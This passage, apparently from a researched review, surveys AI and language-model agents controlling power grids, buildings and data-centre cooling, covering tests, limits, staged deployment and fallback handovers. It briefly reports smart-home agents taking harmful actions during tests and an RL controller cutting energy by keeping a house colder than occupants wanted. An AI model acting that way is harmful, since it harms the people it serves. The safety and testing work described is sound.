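3. The planner replies with a list of commands in a fixed format. It may open or close a switch, add a battery or curtail load, and its instructions tell it to try them in that order, so that cutting off customers comes last.
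4. An executor applies the commands to a copy of the network and runs a conventional power-flow calculation.
5. A validator checks that the violations have gone and that no new ones have appeared. If the plan has made no improvement, the system restores the earlier state and the planner tries again.
6. At the end, another agent writes an explanation of what was done.

Zhang and colleagues tested six models as planners on standard test networks with up to 69 connection points and up to 29 simultaneous violations. Four models solved every scenario, while the two smallest solved 63 and 44 per cent. The fastest of the four took under six seconds on average, and the largest took more than 16.

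The loop is well designed because errors in the planner's reasoning do no harm as long as the power-flow calculation exposes them. But all the tests were run in simulation, and one permitted action was to place a new battery wherever it would help, which no control room can do during an emergency. Zhang and colleagues call the work exploratory and have not yet compared it with standard optimisation software. The tests therefore show that a language model can find a workable repair on a small network, but not that a utility needs a language model to do so.

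A language model does much worse when it cannot check its repairs and try again. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, which diagnoses a simulated failure, tries a repair, recalculates the power flow and tries again if violations remain. For comparison, a language model given only one attempt at each repair fully repaired none of the failures in two groups of test cases and 23 per cent in the third.

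### Agents that run studies

Many grid agents don't attempt control. For example, GridMind (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025), from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, answers engineers' questions. One agent finds the cheapest dispatch, and another simulates the loss of each line to test the N−1 rule. Their tools can open a test network, change a load, run a solver and report the results. The instructions forbid the model to make up solver results, and the software takes each number in the answer from stored solver output.

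All six models that Jin and colleagues tested solved the dispatch problem on a network with 118 connection points. When asked for the five most critical lines, five models gave the same list and a worst overload of 137 per cent. GPT-5 Mini's list differed by one line, and it reported a worst overload of 165 per cent. All six used the same solver and network, so the difference came from how GPT-5 Mini ran the study or chose among the results. Taking every number from a solver prevents invented figures, but the agent can still run the wrong calculation.

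In one printed example, the agent reported 4,242 MW of load but only 3,868 MW of generation, which is impossible on a working grid. The software's quality check scored the solution 7.2 out of 10. The agent pointed out the gap, suggested that the totals might not measure the same thing, and recommended checking them. The likely cause is harmless, since the log lists 53 generators and the test network has 54. The warning would be useful to an attentive engineer, but a program that passed the result straight to a dispatch system would need a check to stop it.

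*Grid-Mind* (2026), a different system despite its similar name, studies whether a new power plant or large customer can connect to the grid. It adds a check that flags any number in the model's finished answer that didn't come from a tool. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) is aimed at transmission control rooms, but it too is for decision support, like the earlier eGridGPT.

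### Agents that send commands

*Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) reports the clearest 2026 experiment with agents that act on their own. The experiment connected nine models to Home Assistant, a widely used home-control program, through more than 90 tools. Home Assistant ran live with simulated devices. The agents had to prepare a house for a power cut, ration its stored energy and restore its devices afterwards. Their instructions for the last stage copied a grid operator's routine: assess the damage, isolate the faults, restore critical devices first, and report.

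In 405 runs with the original instructions, the best models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, fixed 96 and 94 per cent of the faults respectively, while GPT-5 Nano fixed only 20 per cent. Qwen3.8-27B needs only about 14 GB of memory, so it can run on a home computer with battery power and would still work if the internet connection failed. Some agents also took harmful actions, which the repair rates do not measure.

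Among commercial products, Honeywell's Forge Cognition has gone furthest towards this kind of control in a large building, although its agents don't yet act alone. Lichtenberg reported in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell* (2026) that the company tried it on about 900 pieces of equipment at Voyager, Nvidia's headquarters building in California. It has manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, but Honeywell's chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, has not made the last available. He expects people to stay in the loop for another two to three years, after which customers will decide when to switch to it.

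Honeywell says the system cut unnecessary BMS alerts at Voyager by up to 90 per cent. Lichtenberg gives no figure for real alarms that the system wrongly dismissed, which an owner would need before relying on it. The agents also found that heating seemed to be running in some zones despite mild weather. Venkatarayalu puts the possible energy saving at close to 10 per cent, but the building has not yet achieved this. In October 2026 the project was still a pilot, according to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026).

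Utilities have been more cautious. Wilden reported the same month that utilities were using AI for jobs such as forecasting demand and deciding which equipment to maintain first, but that uneven results were holding back wider use.

The table separates the systems by what their agents can reach.

| System | Where it ran | What the agent may do | What carries out the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridMind | Simulated grids | Change loads in a model and run studies | Nothing outside the model |
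| Grid-Agent | Simulated grids | Switch lines, add batteries and cut load | A program, on a copy of the simulated grid |
| Yokohama office agent | Real office | Recommend setpoints or switching off | People, by hand |
| Forge Cognition | Real headquarters building | Sort alarms and suggest savings | Operators, who make the decisions |
| Smart-home agents | Live software, simulated devices | Change settings and switch devices | The agent's own commands |

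The research on buildings is just as limited. Of the 66 studies that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed, four reached the pilot stage and none reported sustained operation. The reviewers rated none as ready for industry now. Fifteen studies dealt with control, and 12 of those used only simulation. For data centres, *LC-Opt* (2025) offers language-model controllers that generate explanations of their actions, but they control cooling in a simulation of the Frontier supercomputer.

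### The safeguards that supporters propose

Supporters usually propose restricting the agent's tools, testing its actions in a simulator, and extending its authority in stages. Few want to give an agent unrestricted control of a plant. Venkatarayalu told Lichtenberg that he wouldn't deploy Honeywell's agents without the company's conventional control system in place.

Restricting an agent's tools works best when ordinary code enforces the restriction. In Yokohama, the 18–26°C range was an instruction in the prompt, and people checked each setting. If the agent had written setpoints directly, a tool that rejected any value outside the range would have been safer. Neubauer and colleagues found no such formal layer between the model and the equipment in the control prototypes they reviewed. They recommend adding one, along with independent sensors and a hard-coded fallback controller.

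Agents in other fields have the same gap. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and examined five commercial agents. The commercial agents mostly either asked the user for permission repeatedly or let another AI judge whether an action was acceptable. Constant requests would turn a building operator's approval into a formality, while an AI judge may make mistakes. The survey recommends rules that ordinary software can enforce without asking the user each time.

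The owner of a cooling plant could set such rules for each tool. The agent might read any sensor and run any simulation without asking. It could change a setpoint by up to one degree within fixed limits, but would need a person's approval to make a larger change or start a chiller. It would have no tool for editing control code or switching off an alarm. The owner could then widen the permissions as the record of accepted and rejected suggestions grew. This would be close to what supporters of autonomy inside fixed limits propose, with a language model choosing the setpoints.

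Neubauer and colleagues favour a more modest arrangement for now, in which MPC or reinforcement learning controls the building and the language model explains the controller's choices to the operators. This keeps much of the benefit, since operators often reject controllers they can't understand. It saves less set-up work, because somebody still has to build the controller.

### Slow and varying answers

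Language models are slow compared with control equipment. Neubauer and colleagues found that HVAC agents take seconds to minutes to respond, while some control loops need a decision within a second or a few seconds. GridMind took 25 to 93 seconds to identify the critical lines.

Supporters reply that the agent doesn't need to run the fast loop. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes manufacturing designs in which a language model sits above the existing automation, reads its event reports and issues coordinated instructions. In a building, the local loops would keep moving valves and fans while the agent reconsidered the setpoints every few minutes. Sawada and colleagues chose two hours because the office warmed and cooled slowly. The reply is convincing for setpoints. On a grid, a half-minute delay rules out frequency control but would be acceptable for rescheduling generators over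 the next hour.

Working slowly does not stop a language model's answers from varying. In a preliminary test, Sawada and colleagues described four imaginary rooms to GPT-4 and asked how much to cool each one to reach 22°C. In one answer, it proposed more cooling for a room at 19°C than for one at 23°C. GPT-4 ranked the rooms consistently in only about 30 per cent of the trials. Later models gave steadier answers with the full prompt, but the middle half of their suggested setpoints could still span about 2°C.

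Taking the most frequent of ten answers reduces the variation but requires running the model ten times. Sawada and colleagues also found that a single answer was more stable when they asked the model to justify each setting from the data. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, more than 90 per cent of such answers were within 0.5°C of the average of ten ordinary ones. This result does not show that the settings were correct, because a model can give consistent answers that are wrong.

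Three models chose identical settings for the office, but each gave a different mathematical justification. GPT-4o prioritised saving energy, while Gemini 2.0 prioritised comfort. An operator can use such an explanation to look for a misread sensor or an overlooked complaint, but shouldn't treat it as proof that the setting is right.

Changes to the model or its instructions can matter more than variation between runs. In the smart-home experiment, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez used a program to improve the agents' results by rewriting their instructions. With the new instructions, Qwen3.8-27B kept more charge in the car battery during the power cut, but the share of critical demand it met fell from 84 to 62 per cent. Neubauer and colleagues note that cloud providers sometimes update their models without notice, so an owner may test one version and end up running another. Running the model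 on the owner's computer avoids unannounced updates, but the owner would still have to repeat the tests after every change to the model, its instructions or its tools.

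## Do limits and tests catch the failures that occur?

Fixed limits, and tests repeated after every change, help an owner only if they catch the failures that matter. Limits act while the controller runs, blocking an action or returning the plant to its old rules when a value goes out of range. Tests are done earlier and can give people grounds to withhold authority from the controller. Published field trials suggest that limits and tests catch different faults, and that both miss some faults. The best record is the 2022 paper by Luo and colleagues on their two cooling trials, which describes the problems as fully as the savings.

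### Models that predicted well but ignored their own actions

Early in the project, the team found that its neural networks often predicted well without using the settings the controller was supposed to choose. The conventional sequence had kept many settings constant throughout the historical records, so the networks could predict energy use from the weather and the load alone.

A network that ignores actions is useless for control, because the controller ranks candidate actions by their predicted effects and the network gives them all the same score. The check on future sensor readings fails too, because it uses the same networks. Limits on actions would still keep each setting within its range, but they don't prevent bad settings within that range. The usual test of a model, its average error on past data, doesn't reveal the problem either.

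Luo and colleagues therefore wrote unit tests, small checks of one behaviour at a time. Each test takes a real situation, changes one setting while holding everything else fixed, and compares the change in the prediction with the change that engineers expect. One test starts with the chillers set to 42°F and moves the setpoint half a degree up or down. Another changes the number of chillers. In mild weather, two chillers used more energy than one at a cooling load of about 700 kW, but less at about 2,800 kW. The team collected a few dozen such relationships and combined them into one score:

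score = average of |predicted change − expected change| / typical size of the change

A lower score is better, and the score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. To lower it, the team cut the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and gave different groups of predictions their own inputs. This sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error, which the team accepted. The networks still failed to learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use, so the team trained them only on data from the AI's own operation. This left out the data from the conventional sequence, which was about ten times as much. The trials were too short to show how much each remedy helped.

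*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar fault in a simulator built from hotel records to train a controller for chilled-water valves. On 26 of 45 units, simulated energy use fell as the valve opened, whereas in the raw data the two rose and fell together. On some units the simulator had also learned that open valves go with hot rooms, because the old control loop opened the valve when a room got hot. A controller trained on that pattern could learn to close the valve to cool the room. A check on the direction of the energy response exposed the first error. Forcing the response to have the right sign also cut the error in six-hour energy predictions about sixfold, but the team later abandoned the simulator and trained on recorded data instead.

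A controller that keeps learning needs such checks after every update. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran an RL controller for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. The controller updated its model of the house daily, and its estimate of the area through which the sun heats the house drifted below zero, which implied that sunshine cools the house. The controller still behaved reasonably because the model had a simple physical structure, and no operating limit would have revealed the error. A test that adds sunshine and checks that the predicted temperature rises would have revealed it, but unit tests cover only the relationships that somebody thought to write down.

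### The gap between simulator and plant

A simulator can test situations that would be dangerous or expensive to create on the plant, but the results are only as reliable as the simulator is accurate. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator that Google Research and several universities developed for office buildings. A technician set it up for a two-storey building in California in under three hours. The team tuned its physical constants on two days of July data and tested it on the third day. The simulated temperatures differed from the real ones by 0.56°C on average, compared with 1.6°C without tuning.

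After 24 hours, the simulated building was too cold around the edges and, on the first floor, too warm in the middle, a pattern the average does not show. It also seemed to respond less to the daily cycle than the real building did. Tuning had produced an implausibly high rate of heat exchange with the outside air, probably because this compensated for radiation, which the simulator left out. (Contributors have since added a model of radiation inside the building.) A constant that compensates for missing physics in July may be wrong in January, and a controller that passes its tests in such a simulator may have learned to exploit the error. Goldfeder and colleagues have not yet run a controller trained this way on the real buildings.

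They also warn that a model can predict well and still respond wrongly to control inputs. They test a separate neural model of a building by varying the heating and cooling input between −4 and 4 kW and counting every case in which more cooling raises the predicted temperature. Luo and colleagues' unit tests use the same idea.

Other researchers compare controllers on BOPTEST, a shared suite of detailed building simulations. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) tested a predictive controller on BOPTEST's model of a heated house in Brussels. The controller had exact forecasts, which no real building has, and its simplified model of the house had a typical error of 0.25°C. Liebeskind and colleagues note that even a hard comfort limit holds only as far as the model and forecasts are accurate.

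Few published results come from field tests. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) found that only 4 per cent of 2,892 papers on these methods reported field work. An earlier review, cited in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, found that 11 per cent of reinforcement learning studies had tested a controller in a real building. Simulation is a good way to reject bad controllers, but before accepting a controller, an owner also needs to test it on the plant, with limits set on the quantities the sensors actually measure.

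### Limits that conflict or leave something out

The limits also need testing. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, the software could guarantee that it enforced all 59 limits on actions, but at times no action satisfied them all. The plant then went back to its conventional sequence, and engineers had to work out which limits conflicted. Some limits depended on values chosen by the facility manager, and they interacted in ways nobody had foreseen. As an invented example, one rule might require two pumps above a certain load while another allows only one pump per running chiller, so no choice would satisfy both rules when a single chiller is running above that load.

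Comparing the AI with the conventional sequence also revealed limits that were too tight. Several times, the conventional sequence took actions that the AI would have chosen if its limits had allowed them. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to relax those limits. Such a comparison is an easy way to find overly tight limits, but it can't find a missing limit unless one of the controllers has entered the state that the limit should forbid.

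No controller could guarantee the 24 limits on sensor readings, because the weather or the load can push a reading out of range after the controller has acted. The conventional sequence broke the limits about as often as the AI did, and at times some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. A rule of no violations would therefore have disqualified the controller that the sites already used. A fairer test is whether the AI does worse than that controller. Two controllers with equal violation rates can still differ in how large their violations are, so it is also useful to measure the size of the worst violation, as Su and colleagues do in their list of performance measures.

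An AI can also respect every limit and still do something its owner didn't want, because its reward omits something or gives it too little weight. In the Indiana house, the software never allowed a setpoint below 17°C. The occupants still reported discomfort three times, twice when the house was at 18°C, the temperature they had said they preferred for that time. The RL controller used 20.9 per cent less energy than a constant setpoint after adjusting for the weather, but only 8.0 per cent less after also adjusting for the indoor temperature. Much of the saving evidently came from keeping the house colder, at an average of 18.3°C compared with 19.9°C before. Mulayim and colleagues could see this only because they measured comfort and asked the occupants about it.

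Ali and colleagues noticed a similar danger in their hotel controller before it ran anything. A bonus for using less energy than a target could have rewarded the controller for keeping a valve shut while the room became uncomfortable. They therefore set the bonus to zero and kept only the penalty for using too much energy.

The weight on comfort can matter more than the algorithm. Liebeskind and colleagues gave their controllers a reward of the form

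reward = −(energy + w × discomfort)

and tried twelve values of w between 0.02 and 2. At the highest weight, the three algorithms differed by at most 2 per cent in energy use, while switching from this weighted penalty to a strict comfort limit changed energy use by 7 to 33 per cent. Yet researchers usually choose the weights by trial. An owner who reviews the algorithm but not the weight has missed the more influential choice.

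A limit can catch a failure only if someone has thought of the quantity involved and installed a sensor for it. The reward in the Google simulator, for example, includes comfort, energy cost and carbon emissions but not indoor air quality, which Goldfeder and colleagues suggest adding as another reward term or as a limit. Without either, a controller might save energy by bringing in less fresh air. Similarly, a controller that raises the chilled water temperature may let humidity rise, because a warmer coil removes less moisture.

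### Faulty data and changing equipment

Thermometers can drift, as the cooling trials showed. When only one chiller was running, its thermometer should have roughly matched the one on the shared supply pipe. The readings did not always match, and they jumped when someone recalibrated the chillers' sensors. A temperature limit can't catch this drift because, as in the server hall example, the limit applies to the thermometer's reading, not to the water's actual temperature. Comparing the two thermometers whenever only one chiller is running can catch it.

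Mineral scale, biofilm, dirt and corrosion reduce a chiller's performance over months or years, and cleaning restores it at once. After these changes, the AI's older records no longer match how the plant performs. Engineers also changed the software that carried out the AI's commands several times during the trials. Daily retraining helps, but each day adds only about 300 examples. A test before deployment doesn't cover later changes, so the owner has to repeat it after a recalibration, a cleaning or a software update.

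The historical data had gaps, physically impossible values, sudden jumps and sensors stuck on one reading. Some sensors used different units from the constants in the limits. If an upper limit of 45 is in degrees Fahrenheit but the sensor reports Celsius, water at 20°C (68°F) passes the check. Luo and colleagues repaired or discarded the bad data and made a checklist, which saved time at the second site. Automatic checks caught many faults during live control, but the team found others only by watching the AI closely or after the plant had gone back to its conventional sequence.

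An AI that learns continuously may also learn from a false reading. The hotel system's temperature forecaster updates its network every five minutes. Five layers of checks screen the data and limit how much any reading can change the network. After three recorded spikes of 3.3°C to 5.1°C, the forecasts settled within 45 minutes. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that a false value within the plausible range still affects the network once. A slowly drifting sensor could supply such values for months.

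Commands can also get lost. In the Indiana house, faults in external software or the measurement system interrupted the RL controller five times, and it lost about seven days of operation. If a lost command is logged as carried out, the controller learns from an action that never happened. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using the data. Su and colleagues similarly want the equipment to acknowledge every command and the software to resend any that get lost. At the hotel, 78 of 104 units showed the AI as in control while it was sending them no commands. Software tests caught this error before it could affect operation.

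### Conditions missing from the records

Tests on past data are weakest when the plant enters a state that the data don't contain. The hotel's records showed that the fans in its room units were always on, but in live operation they were off in 23 per cent of the control cycles. The controller had also never trained on one class of unit, and the valve positions it proposed for those units jumped between extremes. The team saw both problems because the AI was only making proposals at the time. A limit on how fast a valve may move would have reduced the jumps, but it would not have made the proposals sensible.

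The way a building is ordinarily used can change as much as the weather. Ali and colleagues also built a model to estimate energy savings at a second hotel. In December 2025, that hotel used 26 per cent more energy at the same peak outdoor heat and humidity than a year earlier, and the model failed its bias test.

Controllers are harder to test for extreme weather because there may be few past cases to test against. Su and colleagues give this as a reason not to rely on reinforcement learning for grid operation in such conditions. Disagreement among several networks can warn of an unfamiliar state, but networks trained on the same records may all make the same mistake. A limit on a measured value still works in weather that is absent from the training data, provided that the plant can recover after the value crosses the limit.

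### Failures that nobody has published

None of these cases is a serious accident in commercial service. Most come from research teams describing their own trials, and few teams report difficulties. Of the 104 field papers that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed, only 13 reported the costs of deployment, operation and maintenance or discussed related challenges.

Accounts of commercial systems give even less information about failures. Su and colleagues list the gains from several deployments in buildings and power stations, but do not report how many faults or violations occurred. They also assume that any RL system in practical use must already avoid constraint violations, but an owner needs to find out whether it does.

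A lack of reports is weak evidence that failures are rare, because operators may have kept failures private or not recognised them. A stuffy meeting room or a chiller trip looks the same whatever caused it, and many owners keep no record that would connect it to an AI's decision. To turn incident reports into a failure rate, researchers would need to know how many plants AI controls and for how many hours. Owners could provide most of this by publishing the hours under AI control, the number of returns to the old controller, and the size and cause of each violation.

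### Testing in stages

No single test finds every kind of fault, so an owner can increase the AI's authority in steps. Ali and colleagues propose starting with simulation and offline measures, moving to shadow running, in which the AI suggests actions that nobody carries out, and then to an active pilot and certified savings. The sequence below adds short supervised periods before the AI runs for whole days.

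| Stage | The AI's authority | Faults it can expose | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline checks | None | Wrong cause and effect, conflicting limits, wrong units | How the real plant responds |
| Shadow running | Proposes actions only | Live data faults, extreme proposals | What the proposals would have done |
| Short supervised periods | Acts for hours while an engineer watches | Lost commands, bad immediate responses | Slow effects and other seasons |
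| Alternating days | Acts every other day for months | More violations or less comfort than under the old controller | Rare events and untested seasons |
| Wider authority | Acts on more equipment and in more seasons | Drift, fouling, changes in use | Events rarer than the operating record |

Shadow running takes few resources and, as the hotel shows, is useful. The AI there has been making proposals for 104 units since September 2026. Its software can mark a unit as ready for control after only five hours if the predicted violation rate is below 40 per cent, although the AI still can't send commands until the unit also has "live" status in a separate register. Those thresholds are too loose to serve as a safety test. The four-week criteria for its newer controller are stricter, and the team fixed them in advance. One of them requires the controller's typical proposal to stay within five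 percentage points of the earlier version's valve position. This tests whether the new version behaves like the old one, not whether either controls the hotel well. Ali and colleagues make no claim yet about savings or comfort.

Short supervised trials show whether commands arrive and whether the plant responds as predicted. Su and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning system for burning coal more efficiently, used at four power stations in China. Their experiments lasted 60 to 90 minutes, which is long enough to see combustion improve but too short to see equipment wear.

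Short tests can also make savings look larger than they are. Khabbazi and colleagues found that cost savings in homes averaged 57 per cent in tests shorter than a week and 22 per cent in longer ones. They suspect that heat stored in the building explains the difference. When an AI lets a heated building cool, the walls and floors release heat for a while, and the old controller has to replace it after the test. Of the commercial tests whose duration they knew, 46 per cent lasted less than a week. Tests on part of a commercial building also reported savings of 27 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for whole buildings, perhaps because neighbouring rooms supplied some of the heat. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) makes the same criticism of tests on part of a building.

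The cooling trials ran the two controllers on alternate days, which gave both similar weather. But if heat stored in a building takes several days to even out, discarding the first two hours after each switch may not remove its effect. For a heavy building, alternating weeks might be more reliable, though the trial would take longer. The hotel team estimates that its own pilot would need about four weeks to measure a 10 per cent saving to within 5 percentage points at 68 per cent confidence. A 5 per cent saving would take about four months to measure with the same relative precision.

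A controller that retrains every night can't go through all the stages each time, but the offline checks can still run automatically. At the hotel, the newer system scores each night's candidate controller on days kept out of training, and engineers can restore the previous version by copying one file. For grids, Su and colleagues recommend also staging deployment by application, starting with buildings and microgrids, then regional grids, and only then critical functions.

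### Three clean months and a once-in-ten-years event

Suppose that a brief combination of events, such as a chiller failing on a very hot afternoon, occurs once in ten years on average and defeats the controller every time. If such events occur at random, the chance that *T* years of AI control include at least one is

1 − e<sup>−T/10</sup>

For a three-month trial, *T* is 0.25 and the chance is 2.5 per cent. If the AI is in charge only on alternate days, the chance falls to 1.2 per cent. An owner who initially put the probability of this flaw at 50 per cent should lower it to 49.7 per cent after a clean trial of this kind. If the event occurs only in midsummer, a trial in autumn provides no evidence about the flaw.

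If a trial runs for *T* years without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*T* a year, at 95 per cent confidence.

| Time under AI control without a failure | Chance of including a once-in-ten-years event | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks (three months of alternating days) | 1.2% | 2 a month |
| 3 months | 2.5% | 1 a month |
| 1 year | 9.5% | 3 a year |
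| 30 years | 95% | 1 in ten years |

The longest field test in the review by Khabbazi and colleagues lasted one year. A company could collect 30 years of experience faster by running, for example, 120 plants for three months, but only if the plants are similar and fail independently. A regional heatwave or a faulty software update can affect them all at once, so 120 plants may provide much less evidence than their total hours suggest.

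Creating a rare event is more efficient than waiting for it. If the controller handles all 30 varied simulations of a chiller failing on a hot afternoon, the owner can be 95 per cent confident that the controller would fail in no more than about one such event in ten. As the event occurs once in ten years, that means the controller would fail from this cause no more than about once a century. The calculation depends on the simulator being accurate in the conditions for which there is least data to check it. Engineers can test part of the response on the plant by switching off a chiller on a warm day with staff standing by, or by feeding the AI a false temperature while it runs in shadow mode. They can test only for events they have thought of.

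## Can a person or a backup controller take over in time?

Testing never finds every failure, so all four positions depend on something that can take over from the AI. This may be the plant's old control sequence, an operator or a backup that engineers have verified. It has to detect the fault, take control and get the equipment to respond before the plant crosses its limit.

### A sound handover, step by step

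Suppose an AI running in the cloud chooses the setpoints for a cooling plant. A sound handover to the fallback controller would work as follows:

1. Every ten seconds, the AI sends the plant's local controller a time-stamped signal, known as a heartbeat, to show that it is still running.
2. The local controller declares a fault when three heartbeats in a row fail to arrive, when a measurement crosses its limit, or when the AI's data stop changing.
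3. It then ignores the AI's commands and activates the fallback controller, which has been reading the sensors in standby and starts from the equipment's present settings.
4. The fallback moves the setpoints gradually, because an abrupt change can trip a chiller. It moves them faster if the temperature is already close to its limit.
5. A lock stops the AI from resuming control until a person has found the cause. Otherwise an unreliable network link could switch control back and forth all night.
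6. The local controller and the fallback are at the plant, so they still work when the network is down.

Google's cooling system has most of these features, although Gamble and Gao mention no lock.

A heartbeat is weak evidence that the AI is working, because a program can keep sending it after the part that makes control decisions has stopped. The local controller could also test the AI's responses, for example by sending it an invented high temperature on a test channel and checking that it calls for more cooling.

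### A backup that inherited the fault

On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. One cause was a failed handover between computers at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, although AI was not to blame. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reports that FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled soon after 14:14 while processing a single event, and new data piled up behind it. At 14:41 its server failed, and the programs on it moved automatically to a backup server. The alarm program was still stalled after the move, and the backup failed 13 minutes after the first server.

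Technicians restarted the first server. By 15:08 their diagnostics confirmed that every expected process was running, but the alarm program still produced no alarms. The technicians didn't check with the control room.

Nothing warned FirstEnergy's operators that their alarms had failed, so they took the silence to mean that the grid was fine. While both servers were down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds, and the pens on the wall charts kept drawing the last valid reading as a flat line. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines failed after touching overgrown trees, although none was carrying more than 93 per cent of its rated load. Neighbouring companies telephoned with warnings, but when one reported a line trip, a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004),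 the operators took about an hour and a half to suspect that the alarms had failed.

By then the only effective repair was a complete restart of the control system. The operators decided against it because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even fewer tools until the restart finished. At 15:35 a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, saw that the third line was overloaded and asked PJM to arrange 350 MW of relief by cutting scheduled power trades. Such cuts usually take effect after 30 to 60 minutes, but the line failed six minutes after the request. Operators had the authority to disconnect customers immediately, but they did not know enough about the state of the grid to do so.

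A backup controller could fail in the same way as the AI if it copied the AI's corrupted data. It should therefore start from a clean state and read the sensors directly. A separate device should sound the alarm when supervision is lost.

### No universal safe state

A burner control can make a furnace safe by shutting off the fuel. An office building can usually go back to its ordinary control schedule, and if that schedule doesn't suit the day's conditions, people are uncomfortable for a few hours.

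A server hall needs cooling for as long as its servers run. Holding the last setpoint is reasonable if the network has failed, but not if the AI chose that setpoint by mistake. Switching everything to full cooling protects the servers, but starting every chiller at once may overload a backup generator. The fallback therefore needs a different response for each kind of fault.

Operators can't make a grid safe by switching it off, because the blackout is the harm they are trying to prevent. After the Iberian blackout of April 2025, restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation. Holding generators at their current output can work for a short time. FirstEnergy lost automatic generation control twice on the day of the 2003 blackout, for about 15 minutes each time, and neither loss appears to have caused harm. During a steep evening rise in demand,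 the same pause would leave a growing shortfall for other generators to cover.

### How long a server hall can wait

The time before a hall overheats is

time = margin × heat needed per degree ÷ (heat produced − heat removed)

The hypothetical server hall described earlier gives off 1,000 kW of heat, warms by one degree for every 100 MJ and is two degrees below its temperature limit. If cooling stops completely, it reaches that limit after 200 seconds. An AI that acts every five minutes might not act again until the hall is a degree above the limit.

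Suppose the local controller takes 30 seconds to detect the fault and the pumps and fans take another 60 seconds to recover. The hall warms by 0.9°C, which is acceptable. If an operator has to respond instead, and receives the alarm after 30 seconds and takes two minutes to read it and decide, cooling returns ten seconds too late, at 210 seconds including the recovery time.

A bad setpoint is more likely to reduce cooling than to stop it. With 700 kW of cooling left, the hall has 11 minutes, and with 900 kW it has 33. An operator could correct many such mistakes in time if an alarm reported them promptly.

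Real halls can warm much faster. In 2008, all seven chillers stopped at the Irish company Hosting365, and the temperature rose by about 2°C a minute, according to Data Center Knowledge's *How Much Time, Once the Cooling Fails?* (2008). At that rate, a two-degree margin lasts one minute. Lin, Zhang and VanGilder, in *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, put the maximum rate at 5°C a minute or more. At 5°C a minute, the same margin would last 24 seconds. They work for Schneider Electric, which sells data centre equipment, and their figures come from models. Mission Critical Magazine's *Maintaining Cooling in a Hot Crisis* reports a supplier's study in which halls with 5 kW per cabinet shut down within three minutes of a power cut, and those with 10 kW per cabinet in under a minute.

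There was much more time to take over in an experiment by Tradat, Puvvadi and colleagues, who stopped the cooling fans for an aisle of 242 servers drawing 88 kW. With the aisle doors shut, sensors in the aisle took 20 to 40 minutes to reach 27°C, depending on the server. This was a milder failure than losing the chillers, because the servers could still draw cool air from under the floor and through the idle cooling unit.

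The experiment also shows that an operator who takes over could make things worse by relying on the wrong sensors. For one server model, the aisle sensors reached 27°C after 40 minutes with the doors shut, but after only 14 when the doors were opened five minutes into the failure. The servers' own inlet sensors reached it after six minutes with the doors shut and eight with them open, so an operator who relied on those would have opened the doors. Processor temperatures rose faster with the doors open, which supported the aisle sensors. In an earlier experiment, *Chip to Chiller Experimental Cooling Failure Analysis* (2016), processor temperatures instead supported the servers' own sensors, which indicated much less time than the room sensors did. An owner needs to find out before a failure which sensors to trust.

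Liquid cooling leaves less time. Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia, in *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, stopped both pumps in a rack whose coolant ran through plates on the chips. At full load, the hottest type of chip automatically began to slow down after 34 seconds with coolant at 20°C, and after 23 seconds with coolant at 45°C. Slowing down protects the chip, but the server does little useful work in the meantime. Those chips were rated at 160 watts. In *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research from late 2025, ASHRAE asks for tests at up to 1,000 watts. ASHRAE has also warned that losing cooling "can be catastrophic" at extreme chip powers, according to Data Center Dynamics' *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory*. A large tank of coolant around the servers can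 prolong the time available, as Davis and Bizo (2023) note in *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*.

| Case | What failed | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid-cooled rack, full load (Alkharabsheh and colleagues) | Both pumps | 23–34 seconds until chips throttle | Measured |
| Same rack, quarter load (Alkharabsheh and colleagues) | Both pumps | 56–82 seconds until chips throttle | Measured |
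| 10 kW cabinets (Mission Critical Magazine) | Power supply | Under 1 minute to shutdown | Supplier's study |
| 5 kW cabinets (Mission Critical Magazine) | Power supply | Within 3 minutes to shutdown | Supplier's study |
| 400 kW room (Lin and colleagues) | All cooling | About 5 minutes until too hot everywhere | Simulated |
| Hosting365 (Data Center Knowledge) | All seven chillers | Above 40°C in places within 15 minutes | Real incident |
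| 88 kW aisle, doors shut (Tradat and colleagues) | Cooling fans | 20–40 minutes to 27°C in the aisle | Measured |

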